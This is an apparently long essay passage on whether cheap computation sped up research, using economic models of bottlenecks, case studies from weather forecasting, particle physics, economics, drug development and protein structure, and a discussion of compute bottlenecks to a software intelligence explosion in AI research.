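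In agriculture, by contrast, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated only 28 per cent of productivity growth, at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons. Machines and land already earned such a large share of farm income that better machines kept raising productivity even without the automation of new tasks, and farm machines outpaced people by a smaller margin than machines did elsewhere. So even in a model designed around weak links, the claim that improving machines on already automated tasks adds little to productivity is weaker for some industries than for others.

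The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms had not been able to use them for anything new. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this is unlikely, since firms would then have had less reason to improve them. The calculation also covers the production of ordinary goods rather than research, and laboratories may have been quicker or slower than factories and shops to find new uses for computers.

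### Slow adjustment

New machines often disappoint until people reorganise their work around them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took decades. Researchers may have been through something similar. An agronomist with free computation, for example, benefits fully only after she learns the statistics for hundreds of small plots, buys equipment that can sow them and persuades a journal that the design is sound. In the model, this would mean that σ is low in the first years and rises as people reorganise their work.

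A delay of constant length can't hide much of the gain, however. Suppose researchers in the imagined field always use computers that are fifteen years out of date. After fifty years they would be using computers from year 35, when computation was already about 400,000 times cheaper than at the start. In the Cobb–Douglas history, they would have gained a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.5 without the delay. In the complements history, the gain would be a factor of 1.1 with or without the delay. So a delay explains flat progress only if most of the reorganisation has yet to happen.

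The delayed gain in research productivity from cheap computation might not have happened if the remaining changes needed machines that could do more than arithmetic. In that case, the delay is a wait for automation that has not yet arrived, and we cannot tell from the record so far how large its effect will be.

### Longer training and bigger teams

Benjamin Jones proposed one of the main alternatives to the bottleneck explanation some 15 years before he applied bottlenecks to AI. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can add to it, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams.

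Later career starts alone can't explain an 18-fold fall in research productivity. If researchers who once trained for five years of a 45-year working life now train for ten, they lose an eighth of their productive years. Narrower specialisation could reduce productivity more. In 1950 one agronomist might have run a wheat trial alone. If the same trial now needs a geneticist, a soil scientist, a statistician and a coordinator, it takes four people's time, some of which they spend explaining things to each other.

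This explanation overlaps with the other two. Each advance takes more effort than the last, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find, but the cause is a bottleneck, because cheap computation never sped up learning. The distinction matters for forecasts. If nature has fewer easy ideas left, a machine that thinks faster faces the same shortage as people do. But if ideas are harder to find because a person takes thirty years to reach the frontier of a subject, a system that has absorbed the literature of several subjects at once might escape much of the problem. Bloom and colleagues' figures can't separate the two, since both would lower growth per researcher in the same way.

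An ageing workforce could have a similar effect without any burden of knowledge. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, says people who study growth worry that an ageing society may become less innovative and that we have used up the great inventions. We could not tell which worry is right from a rise in inventors' age at first patent alone.

### Institutions and incentives

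Research may also have slowed because of how people organise and pay for it. If funders reward a steady supply of papers, a scientist with a faster computer has more reason to publish many small results than to attempt a large one. If grant applications and reports take up a growing part of the week, the time saved by faster calculation goes to paperwork. In both cases, computers could speed up the work enormously with hardly any effect on progress.

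Paperwork behaves like a slow task in the model. If applications, approvals and reports take half of a scientist's time, making everything else instant only doubles her output. But people could remove this bottleneck by changing the rules, while no funder can change the time wheat takes to grow. Someone who infers from the historical record that physical experiments limited research, when paperwork did, would be too pessimistic about laboratories with less paperwork and perhaps too optimistic about AI in laboratories with a lot of it.

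A single institutional cause is unlikely to explain why research productivity fell in so many fields. In the United States, private seed companies do most of the breeding of corn, while universities and government stations do much of the breeding of wheat. These employers have different rules, pay and reasons to do research, but Bloom and colleagues find large falls in both crops. They also find falls in chip firms, which depend on selling their products, and in medicine, which depends on regulators and public funding. The evidence is weaker on whether institutions made the falls larger than they would otherwise have been. Research productivity fell more in corn, where private firms dominate, than in wheat, but nobody has compared the same crop under both systems.

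The bottleneck and institutional explanations lead to different, testable predictions. If institutions are the problem, laboratories in the same field should get very different results from the same computers, depending on who employs and funds them. If bottlenecks are the problem, those laboratories should get similar results, and the differences should be between fields. For example, a field whose researchers spent most of their time on calculation should have gained far more from computers than one whose researchers spent it waiting for patients, animals or crops.

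## What cheap computation did in five research fields

Five fields that come up often in this debate fit fairly well the prediction that computers helped most where researchers used to wait for calculations. People who cite these fields usually knew the outcomes before choosing them, so the fields are illustrations and not a representative sample.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, estimate the temperature, wind and pressure in each, and calculate how the boxes will affect one another over the next few hours and days. This takes a huge amount of arithmetic, which has to be finished before the weather arrives. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that solving even the earliest models of this kind by hand would have taken 204,800 people.

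One study compared the computing power of the US weather agency, NOAA, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. Computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The agency's three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a fall of about a third of a degree in the error, and the figure is almost the same for forecasts four to seven days ahead. On the study's fitted lines, a seven-day forecast in 2017 was off by about 5 degrees, less than a three-day forecast in 1972.

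Small improvements take a lot of computation because the number of boxes grows so quickly. If forecasters halve the length, width and height of each box, they need eight times as many. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which leads the world in this kind of model, shrank its boxes from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. A small error in today's measurements can become a large one by next week, so forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computation by 50 or 100. Many forecasters now want one-kilometre boxes and more detail, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a third of a degree, that would cut it by about 1.1 degrees.

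Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power must grow exponentially to produce steady gains. How discouraging this is depends on whether the gains are measured in absolute or proportional terms, as it did with transistors and bushels of wheat. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by a third of a degree, which was 6 per cent of the error in 1972 but 11 per cent in 2017, so the proportional gain has grown. The linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

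They also report that computing power explains 73 to 94 per cent of the variation in forecast error, but this doesn't mean that computers caused that much of the improvement. Computing power was the only explanation in each regression, and almost anything that improved steadily after the 1970s would have fitted about as well. Satellites and the equations also improved over those decades. The best evidence that computing power matters comes from tests at NOAA, where engineers give a model two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one and check whether the forecast improves. These tests show that more computation helps, but not how much of the past improvement it accounts for.

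Thompson and colleagues' results for chess show how misleading a regression like this can be. Computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in the strength of chess programs between 1957 and 2019, which leaves 12 per cent for better programming and everything else. But they also cite a study that found that a modern program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power. Better programming clearly contributed a great deal, but it arrived alongside better computers, so the regression attributes most of its effect to computing power.

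Weather forecasting is the clearest case of cheap computation leading to progress. Calculation was the bottleneck at the start and remains one today, along with measuring the atmosphere. Forecasting also improved without a large increase in staff. NOAA had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015, while the semiconductor industry was multiplying its researchers to keep its own progress steady. The comparison is rough because NOAA also looks after oceans and fisheries. The forecasting data stop in 2017. Weather services have since begun using AI models trained on decades of past weather, which need far less computation for each forecast, so the old relationship between computing power and accuracy may no longer hold.

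A forecast is also an unusual product of research because people want the result of the calculation itself, whereas in most fields a calculation is only evidence about something else.

### Particle physics

In the early 1950s, physicists could analyse photographs of particle collisions with a projector or microscope, some geometry and a slide rule. Then accelerators became more powerful, and Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber, a tank of superheated liquid in which particles leave trails of bubbles for a camera to record. It produced interesting events about a hundred times as fast as before, and the people measuring the photographs fell far behind. Measurement had become the bottleneck, and it was work that computers could be programmed to do.

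Rosenfeld's *Working With Luie on Bubble Chambers* lists the steps needed to process a million stereo photographs a year: scanning the film, recognising events, following and measuring the tracks, reconstructing each event and searching the results for new particles. Even at ten minutes a photograph, the work would have kept more than 80 people busy full time.

Machines took over these steps one by one. *Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data* (Humphrey and Rosenfeld, 1963) compared several designs for automatic measurement. At Berkeley, a machine did the measuring from July 1963 while people still searched the film for interesting events, according to *The DAPR Production System* (Hall, Pinchak and White, 1965). By then the laboratory also had prototype programs that recognised the patterns themselves. According to *Physics Today* (1966), the most exciting development was that the computer had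 become an active part of the experiment. But a later system, POLLY, deliberately kept a human operator who could help with patterns the computer had difficulty recognising.

After computers removed the backlog, progress in particle physics again depended on accelerators and detectors. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not find it until 2012, at the Large Hadron Collider. Computation became many millions of times cheaper in between, but physicists still needed the collider to produce the particle. They also needed the computation to find it, since only a tiny fraction of the collisions contain anything of interest.

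The economist Bronwyn Hall (not the Hall of the Berkeley report) discussed particle physics in Hall (2025), her published comment on Benjamin Jones's paper. As Jones summarises her argument, computation radically improved some key tasks in the field, but people still do a high share of the important ones. One reason is that new tools can create new work for people. The Berkeley programs are an example. People had to write and test software that could recognise a particle's track, which nobody needed to do when a slide rule was enough.

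Jones's model doesn't account for her point because it has a fixed list of tasks, so machines can only reduce the share left to people. Suppose machines start with a third of the research budget, σ is 0.5, and the machines then become perfect and take over half of the tasks people still do. In the model, research can then become up to nine times as fast. If new human work of equal cost replaces the tasks people gave up, the cap falls back to 2.25 times.

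But this calculation treats the new work only as a burden, when physicists took it on because it let them do things they could not do before. A physicist who writes software to search through billions of collisions does the same share of the work as her predecessor with a slide rule, but accomplishes far more. The human share of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much computers helped, although it is a good reason to doubt that human work will soon stop limiting the pace of research.

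### Empirical economics

Economics never had a backlog like the one in the bubble-chamber laboratories. In his San Francisco talk, Jones says that a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand takes a few seconds in Stata, a standard statistical package. Doing a 45-year career's work in three seconds is a speed-up of about 100 million times.

But economists used to run much smaller regressions, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of the number of variables. At the speeds Nordhaus assumes for hand arithmetic, inverting a matrix for 150 variables, roughly Jones's case, would take about 40 years of full-time work. A regression that an economist might have run in 1950, with five variables and 50 observations, would take about 27 hours.

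If the project took a year, those 27 hours were between 1 and 2 per cent of it. An economist who ran ten such regressions would have spent about a seventh of the year on arithmetic. In Jones's model with σ at 0.5, doing all ten instantly would speed up her research by a factor of at most 1.35. She might well have paid an assistant to do the arithmetic, which would make its share of the cost even smaller. So we would not expect faster regressions of the old kind to transform economics, whether the bottlenecks are strong or weak.

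Jones attributes the lack of any visible acceleration to other steps in research. He thinks economists still don't have the right concepts, or the right strategies for getting decisive answers from data.

His paper gives an example of what a study using confidential US government records now involves. An economist thinks of a question and a way to answer it, applies to the Census Bureau for approval, gets access to a secure data centre and learns how the files are organised. She writes the code, produces her main results and tests whether they hold up under other reasonable choices. Finally, she goes through a review before she can release anything. The computer fits each regression in seconds, so a month's delay in approval would take longer than all the fitting put together.

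The hardest part is often finding a credible design, meaning a comparison that separates cause from coincidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training scheme raises wages. The people who sign up may be more ambitious than those who don't, so they might have earned more anyway. A bigger regression on the same data can't settle this, because the data don't measure ambition. She needs something like a lottery for places, which she has to find or persuade somebody to run.

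Even so, this kind of study needs cheap computation, because nobody could have worked through millions of records by hand. Learning the files and passing the review are new human tasks of the kind Hall has in mind. Economists could now study questions that their predecessors could not, and a count of the time saved on old regressions leaves out that benefit. Nobody knows how much it is worth, and Jones's impression that understanding did not accelerate is about the best evidence available.

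### Drug development

Research productivity is easier to measure in the drug industry, because regulators publish a list of the drugs they approve and companies report their spending. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's Law, which is Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

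In a later essay published by the OECD, Scannell puts the fall at roughly a hundredfold by 2010. He writes that over the same period, the efficiency of important research inputs improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved faster. The two estimates of the fall roughly agree, since halving every nine years for 60 years gives a hundredfold fall, and a slightly slower pace gives an 80-fold one.

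Bloom and colleagues found a much smaller decline, with approvals per effective researcher falling about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. Halving every nine years would give a 30-fold fall over that period. The gap is partly because they divide spending by wages, which rose faster than prices, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Both methods show a large fall, though its size depends heavily on how one counts.

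Cheap computers reached laboratories well after 1950, and cheap sequencing came later still, yet output per dollar kept halving at roughly the old rate. If these tools had helped a great deal, the decline should have slowed, unless something else got worse at about the same time. This is one of the few cases in the debate where we can compare a field before and after its tools became cheap, although a straight line through six decades of uneven data could hide a fairly big change.

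*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a reader's summary of the paper, gives three of its main explanations. New drugs have to improve on those doctors already prescribe, so each success raises the standard. Regulators have become stricter. And companies moved towards screening compounds against a single molecular target, such as one protein, before they fully understood the disease.

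The rising standard is a case of ideas getting harder to find, and stricter regulation is an institutional change that also adds a slow step. None of the models so far include anything like the move to targets. In Jones's model a cheaper task can never do harm, because a sensible laboratory just spends less on it. But if a company screens thousands of compounds against the wrong protein, it will find compounds that match the protein well but don't cure anyone. On this account, cheaper screening may have drawn researchers away from slower methods that were better at picking drugs.

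Suppose a company spends a third of its budget on finding drug candidates and two thirds on testing them in patients, and one candidate in ten succeeds. If finding candidates became free, the company could test 50% more of them and get 50% more drugs for the same money. If instead its researchers got better at judging which compounds work in people, so that two in ten succeeded, it would get twice as many drugs even though nothing had become cheaper. Trials are the slow step, but they cost so much per successful drug because most of them fail.

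Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recommends the 2012 paper as relevant to all of science. The paper's explanations don't seem to apply that widely, because physicists have no regulator and economists have no equivalent of an old, cheap drug that a new idea must beat. The recommendation is more reasonable for the general pattern, in which inputs got much better and the result got worse.

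The hundredfold fall in output per dollar that Scannell measured ends in 2010. US regulators have approved more new drugs a year since the mid-2010s than they did in the 2000s. Although companies have also spent more, output per dollar has probably stopped falling at the old rate. It is still far below its 1950s level.

### Protein structure

Designing a drug often starts with the shape of a protein, because the shape determines what will bind to it. A protein is a chain of small units that folds in the body, and by one early estimate a moderate-sized chain could fold in 10^300 ways. Biologists used to find the shape by experiment, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which could take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of units, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost.

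Protein structure prediction has a regular contest in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have measured, and judges score the predictions from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues find that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 6.7 points. This evidence is much weaker than their evidence on weather. They read about 200 papers from the contest and could extract the computing power for only five models. The figure for the first AlphaFold is an estimate, set at four times the computation that another team used. AlphaFold's designers also had new methods and a large public archive of structures to train on, and five models are too few to separate the effects of these from the effect of computing power.

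Protein structure prediction had the explosion of progress that Jones tests for, if the field is judged by its own goal of predicting shapes. Jones counts AlphaFold as evidence for bottlenecks because he judges it by a wider goal. He says that the outcome can be narrow (the structure of a protein), broader (a drug for one cancer) or very broad (longer lives), and that the same tool looks revolutionary on the first scale and modest on the last. Using a wider goal is reasonable, since patients care about drugs, but it means that the result of the test depends on how broadly the tester defines the field.

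In his talk, Jones says AlphaFold is a huge achievement that will help drug discovery, but not make it ten times as fast. He explains in his paper that to design a cancer drug, researchers identify a harmful mutation and the protein involved, find out how the cell chemically modifies that protein after it folds, and look for a compound that disrupts it strongly with few side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. If finding structures made up 5 per cent of the total cost, having perfect structures for free would speed up the work by about 11 per cent, assuming σ is 0.5.

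Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, take a similar view and regard AlphaFold as a strong aid at the design stage of research. They expect AI to help some fields more than others, and they think biology is well placed because it has so much data. They also expect AI tools to raise scientific productivity by helping people search huge numbers of combinations. GNoME, another DeepMind system, did this for materials. Jones says it suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, but somebody still has to make each one and find a use for it.

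These are informed judgements, and nobody can yet count the drugs that AlphaFold made possible. The version that transformed the field came out in 2021, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, so a project that began with it then would typically finish in the early 2030s. Counting the candidates that enter trials would give an earlier answer, but it would mostly measure the step that became easier.

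AlphaFold also replaced a slow experiment with a calculation, which statistical software never did for economists. This weakens the common assumption, which Jones shares, that experiments will remain the bottleneck however capable machines become. But AlphaFold depended on structures that biologists had spent decades determining in the laboratory. Drug development is held up by the need to learn how compounds affect patients, and nobody has a comparable archive covering thousands of different compounds and thousands of patients.

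### What separates the fields

| Field | What became cheap | Progress towards the final goal | What sets the pace now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Solving the equations of the atmosphere | Three-day error almost halved, 1972–2017 | Calculation and measurement |
| Particle physics | Measuring and recognising tracks | No agreed measure | Accelerators and detectors |
| Economics | Regression | No agreed measure, no obvious jump | Questions, data and credible designs |
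| Drug development | DNA sequencing and other laboratory tools | New drugs per dollar down 80- to 100-fold, 1950–2010 | Finding out what works in patients |
| Protein structure | Predicting shapes | Huge for shapes, too early to tell for drugs | Everything after the shape |

Cheap computation helped most where calculation was the slow step, as it was in weather forecasting throughout and in particle physics during the bubble-chamber years. This is consistent with bottlenecks, but a field that spends more of its budget on calculation would gain more even if σ were 1, so the comparison can't determine σ.

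Any stronger conclusion is risky because of how the cases were chosen. Jones picked economics and AlphaFold to illustrate bottlenecks. Scannell and colleagues studied drugs because output per dollar had collapsed. Thompson and colleagues chose two board games because they are famous tests of computing, along with three applications that rely on large computers. A field where computers made a moderate difference, as they may have in most fields, would not have attracted attention. A fair test would select fields by how much they spent on calculation in a year such as 1970, regardless of what happened next.

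Oil exploration, another of Thompson and colleagues' cases, shows that progress toward the final goal can be a misleading measure of how much computers help. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and use supercomputers to turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. In data on BP's offshore exploratory wells, each tenfold increase in computing power raised the share of wells that struck oil or gas by 43 percentage points. With computing power held constant, the share fell by 14 points a year because the company had already drilled the easy places.

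On those figures, BP had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate from falling. Its computing power grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year between 1999 and 2020, so someone who looked only at the success rate would have seen it slip and might have decided that the computers were useless. The figures are shaky. Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies, but the data for the other three were too thin or too erratic to use. It is also hard to separate the effect of time from that of computing power, which grew nearly every year. And a success rate can't fall by 14 percentage points a year for long, because even from 100% it would reach zero in about seven years. But the basic story is believable. BP used about 200,000 times as much computing power in 2020 as in 1999, and much of it probably went on finding oil in harder places.

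## Machine learning research, where computation grew most

In machine learning, the experiments themselves run on computers. A researcher who thinks she has a better way to train a neural network tests the idea by training one, usually a small one, and measuring its performance. She needs chips the way an agronomist needs a field and a growing season. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom. Over the next 13 years, the computation available for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while human effort at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Both figures are rough estimates from an online debate among AI forecasters, but even if each is wrong by a factor of ten, computation per researcher rose at least a hundredfold.

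If thinking and computation were strong complements in this field, one of them should by now add almost nothing without more of the other. That makes AI research the sharpest test of the bottleneck argument, and the one with the most at stake. Once AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, and smarter ones, which would improve the algorithms again. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion. The main reason to doubt it is that the AI systems would run short of computation for experiments.

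### A ceiling of about thirty

Tom Davidson sets out this objection, and disputes it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the CES formula with two inputs, computation K and cognitive labour L, and gives them equal weight:

speed of software progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Software progress means training a model to the same ability with less computation. His ρ is the θ of Benjamin Jones's model. K and L are both set to 1 at today's levels, so today's speed is also 1. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, which means σ is about 0.83, the limit is 2^5, or 32. So an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today if they had no more chips than companies have now.

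The cap formula for Jones's laboratory would give 64 for the same σ, because that laboratory can spend the money it saves on its other tasks. Davidson holds the chips fixed, so money saved on salaries can't buy more experiments.

The table shows how speed rises with labour at different values of ρ, calculated from his formula.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
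|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI had made the sceptical case using a ρ of −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing and caps the speed-up at about sixfold. Economists' estimates, as Davidson understands them, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and about 100 times. He thinks the true value for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. He says the choice within that range matters little in the early stages, though a thousandfold increase in labour already produces a threefold difference in speed between its two ends.

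His strongest argument against the economists' numbers concerns how they were estimated. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or quicker. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. AI researchers can also test an idea on a smaller model, or stop an experiment early once it is clearly failing, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of either.

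Davidson also argues that a cap below ten is implausible in itself. This argument is weaker, because it rests on his own judgement and on conversations with researchers about the question in dispute. Other researchers have been less optimistic. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five people from leading AI companies, who considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the cognitive labour. From the interviews, Forethought concluded that computation for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. The two views are compatible, since Davidson's formula with ρ at −0.2 gives only ten times the speed for 900 times the labour.

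### The researcher with an abacus

The formula is symmetric, so if it caps the gain from extra thinking, it can also cap the gain from extra chips. In the comments under Davidson's post, a critic asked readers to imagine a company with today's staff whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Modern chips do about 10^16 times as many operations a second as he does. Using the same formula and the same half-and-half weights, the critic argued, the staff could wrongly conclude that these chips would speed up their work only a few times over. Similarly, a company with today's chips and one slow researcher could conclude that billions of superintelligences would hardly outpace him.

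Davidson replied that the equal weights are meant to describe the present. AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input is close to useless now. At the abacus company, an extra researcher would clearly have nothing to work with.

He is right about this. If the formula holds with equal weights today and ρ at −0.4, computation would carry practically all the weight at the abacus company, and switching to modern chips would speed up research there by a factor of more than 10^15. The staff would go wrong only if they used another company's weights. The abacus example is therefore consistent with the formula, but it shows that estimating the ceiling requires knowing how scarce each input is at the start.

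The critic's historical argument is much harder to answer. Computation per unit of human effort rose about 30,000-fold between 2012 and 2025, taking the middle of the estimates. If computation and human effort have equal weight today and ρ is −0.4, computation must have had 98 per cent of the weight in 2012. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers would then have sped up the field by only 4 per cent. With ρ at −0.2 they would have sped it up by about 80 per cent, and with ρ at −0.1 about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that many more good ideas would have greatly helped AI research in 2012 must therefore reject −0.4, and probably −0.2.

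If the weights were instead equal in 2012, extra computation would be nearly worthless today, and companies would not be spending so much on it. The cost-share test points the same way, since AI companies have not cut computation's share of their budgets as it has become cheaper.

Davidson conceded this was a compelling objection to the simple formula and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

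### Counting experiments instead of chips

He still held that bottlenecks could matter, because researchers may need large experiments more than raw computation. An idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a huge one, so a company has to test it at close to full size. If a "near-frontier" experiment is one that uses 1 per cent of the computation of the company's largest training run, then a company that gets ten times as many chips and makes its largest run ten times as big can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

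On this version, the two inputs have diverged by far less than 30,000-fold. Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen a little over the past decade, while human effort has grown about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. With ρ at −0.4, a tenfold rise in effort would raise the weight on experiments from 28 per cent to the 50 per cent he assumes today. The bottleneck would have tightened, but not by an implausible amount. This would also explain why companies spend so heavily on chips, since they need more every year just to keep the number of large experiments steady.

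His original post includes an argument against this version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. But a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. The relevant number is probably how many experiments each company can run, and nobody has a good record of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development computation in 2024 on final training runs. The rest would have been enough for 900 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of those final runs combined. Without similar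 figures for earlier years, we cannot tell whether the number of experiments a company can run has risen or fallen.

The critic also imagined a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. Davidson considers this the best argument against the near-frontier version. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, these researchers already have more chips than they can use, and extra ones would be almost worthless. Davidson doubts that, because they could have a computer search automatically through thousands of network designs, or run every test at full size instead of choosing carefully. Evolution produced brains without any thinking, by trying a vast number of variations.

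This objection would not apply if the bottleneck were one-sided. Perhaps extra computation always helps, while extra thinking stops helping once researchers have designed their experiments as well as anyone can. The critic found this somewhat plausible, though it implies that if companies keep expanding computation and thinking together, more thinking will eventually add nothing.

Experiments that must happen one after another are a different kind of limit. If a researcher needs the result of a week-long training run before she can design the next, being cleverer won't shorten the wait, and more chips help only to the extent that she can split the run between them. Of the limits on machine learning, this is the most like waiting for wheat to ripen. The growth of computation since 2012 is little evidence against it, because the critic's figures count total computation and not the time each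 run takes. Davidson accepts that the limit applies to some extent. He doubts that it is severe, because a strong version would mean that extra research becomes pointless beyond some scale, and no science has reached that point. But other sciences added their researchers over decades, which left time for many rounds of experiments, so their history doesn't show what happens when thinking speeds up and each round of experiments takes as long as before.

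### Two estimates from four companies

All these arguments use guessed values of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

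A company that minimizes its research costs will use more computation per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages, and σ determines how much more. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of computation per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of computation, and took the slope as their estimate of σ. They found 2.58, which makes computation and researchers easy substitutes and would allow unlimited gains from extra thinking.

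They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of raw computation, by controlling for the computation each company used for training. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking does not help without more experiments.

A simplified example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training run grows a thousandfold, and a company gives each researcher a thousand times as much computation. Measured in chips, use per researcher has risen far more than the price has fallen, which implies a σ of 3. Measured in near-frontier experiments, use per researcher has not changed, even though each experiment now costs a hundred times as much relative to wages, which implies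 a σ of 0.

The σ near 0 also follows almost directly from how the data were constructed. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Under this assumption, each company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and prices can affect only the size of its staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments used about nine times as much computation as final training runs, not a third as much, although the two sources may define these categories differently. The regression would be unaffected if the ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but not if the ratio changed over the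 decade.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include salespeople as well as scientists. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a non-profit, and the other wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu report that the contrast holds in every variation they tried, but the high estimate is less stable than that suggests. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when only data from 2020 onwards are used. With a different way of calculating the price of computation, it is 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1, and even at face value it would put Davidson's cap above 300. The near-frontier estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the variations. In these data, raw computation therefore looks at worst like a weak complement to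 thinking. The σ near 0 for experiments is reliable only if the assumption that produced it holds.

σ matters so much to Whitfill and Wu because it affects whether progress can accelerate without limit once AI systems take over the research. In their model, if σ is below 1, the gain from extra AI researchers has a ceiling, and progress accelerates without limit only if φ is above 1, so that each advance makes the next easier. But if φ were above 1, human researchers alone would eventually set off the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit as long as φ and λ add up to more than 1, where λ measures how well extra researchers avoid duplicating each other's work.

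Their condition for complements assumes that better algorithms help only the AI researchers. But as Forethought points out, if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Both inputs then grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck, so φ and λ need only add up to more than 1, even when σ is low. This no longer holds in the near-frontier version, because better algorithms also raise the ability of the largest model, and experiments must keep up with it. It holds again if the company stops enlarging its best model for a while and uses the computation this saves to run more experiments.

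### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Computation helps researchers find ideas, but it may also determine how much those ideas help. Anson Ho made this case for Epoch AI in February 2026, drawing on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They compared the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, meaning the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much computation to predict text equally well. At 3 × 10^16 operations, the Transformer was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

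Most of that gain comes from two ideas, the Transformer and a change in how companies divide computation between model size and the amount of training text. The other innovations in the comparison add little. A few people had these ideas within a few years, and the gains kept growing long afterwards because companies kept building bigger models.

This complicates the historical argument against bottlenecks. The critic argued that extra thinking has stayed valuable while computation grew 100-million-fold, but some of the progress credited to thinking may have come from the growth in computation, which made old ideas more valuable each year. If computation stopped growing, new ideas in AI research might be worth much less than the past record suggests. Researchers might also miss some ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at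 small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training models to reason before they answer would probably have been a waste of effort with a model as small as GPT-2.

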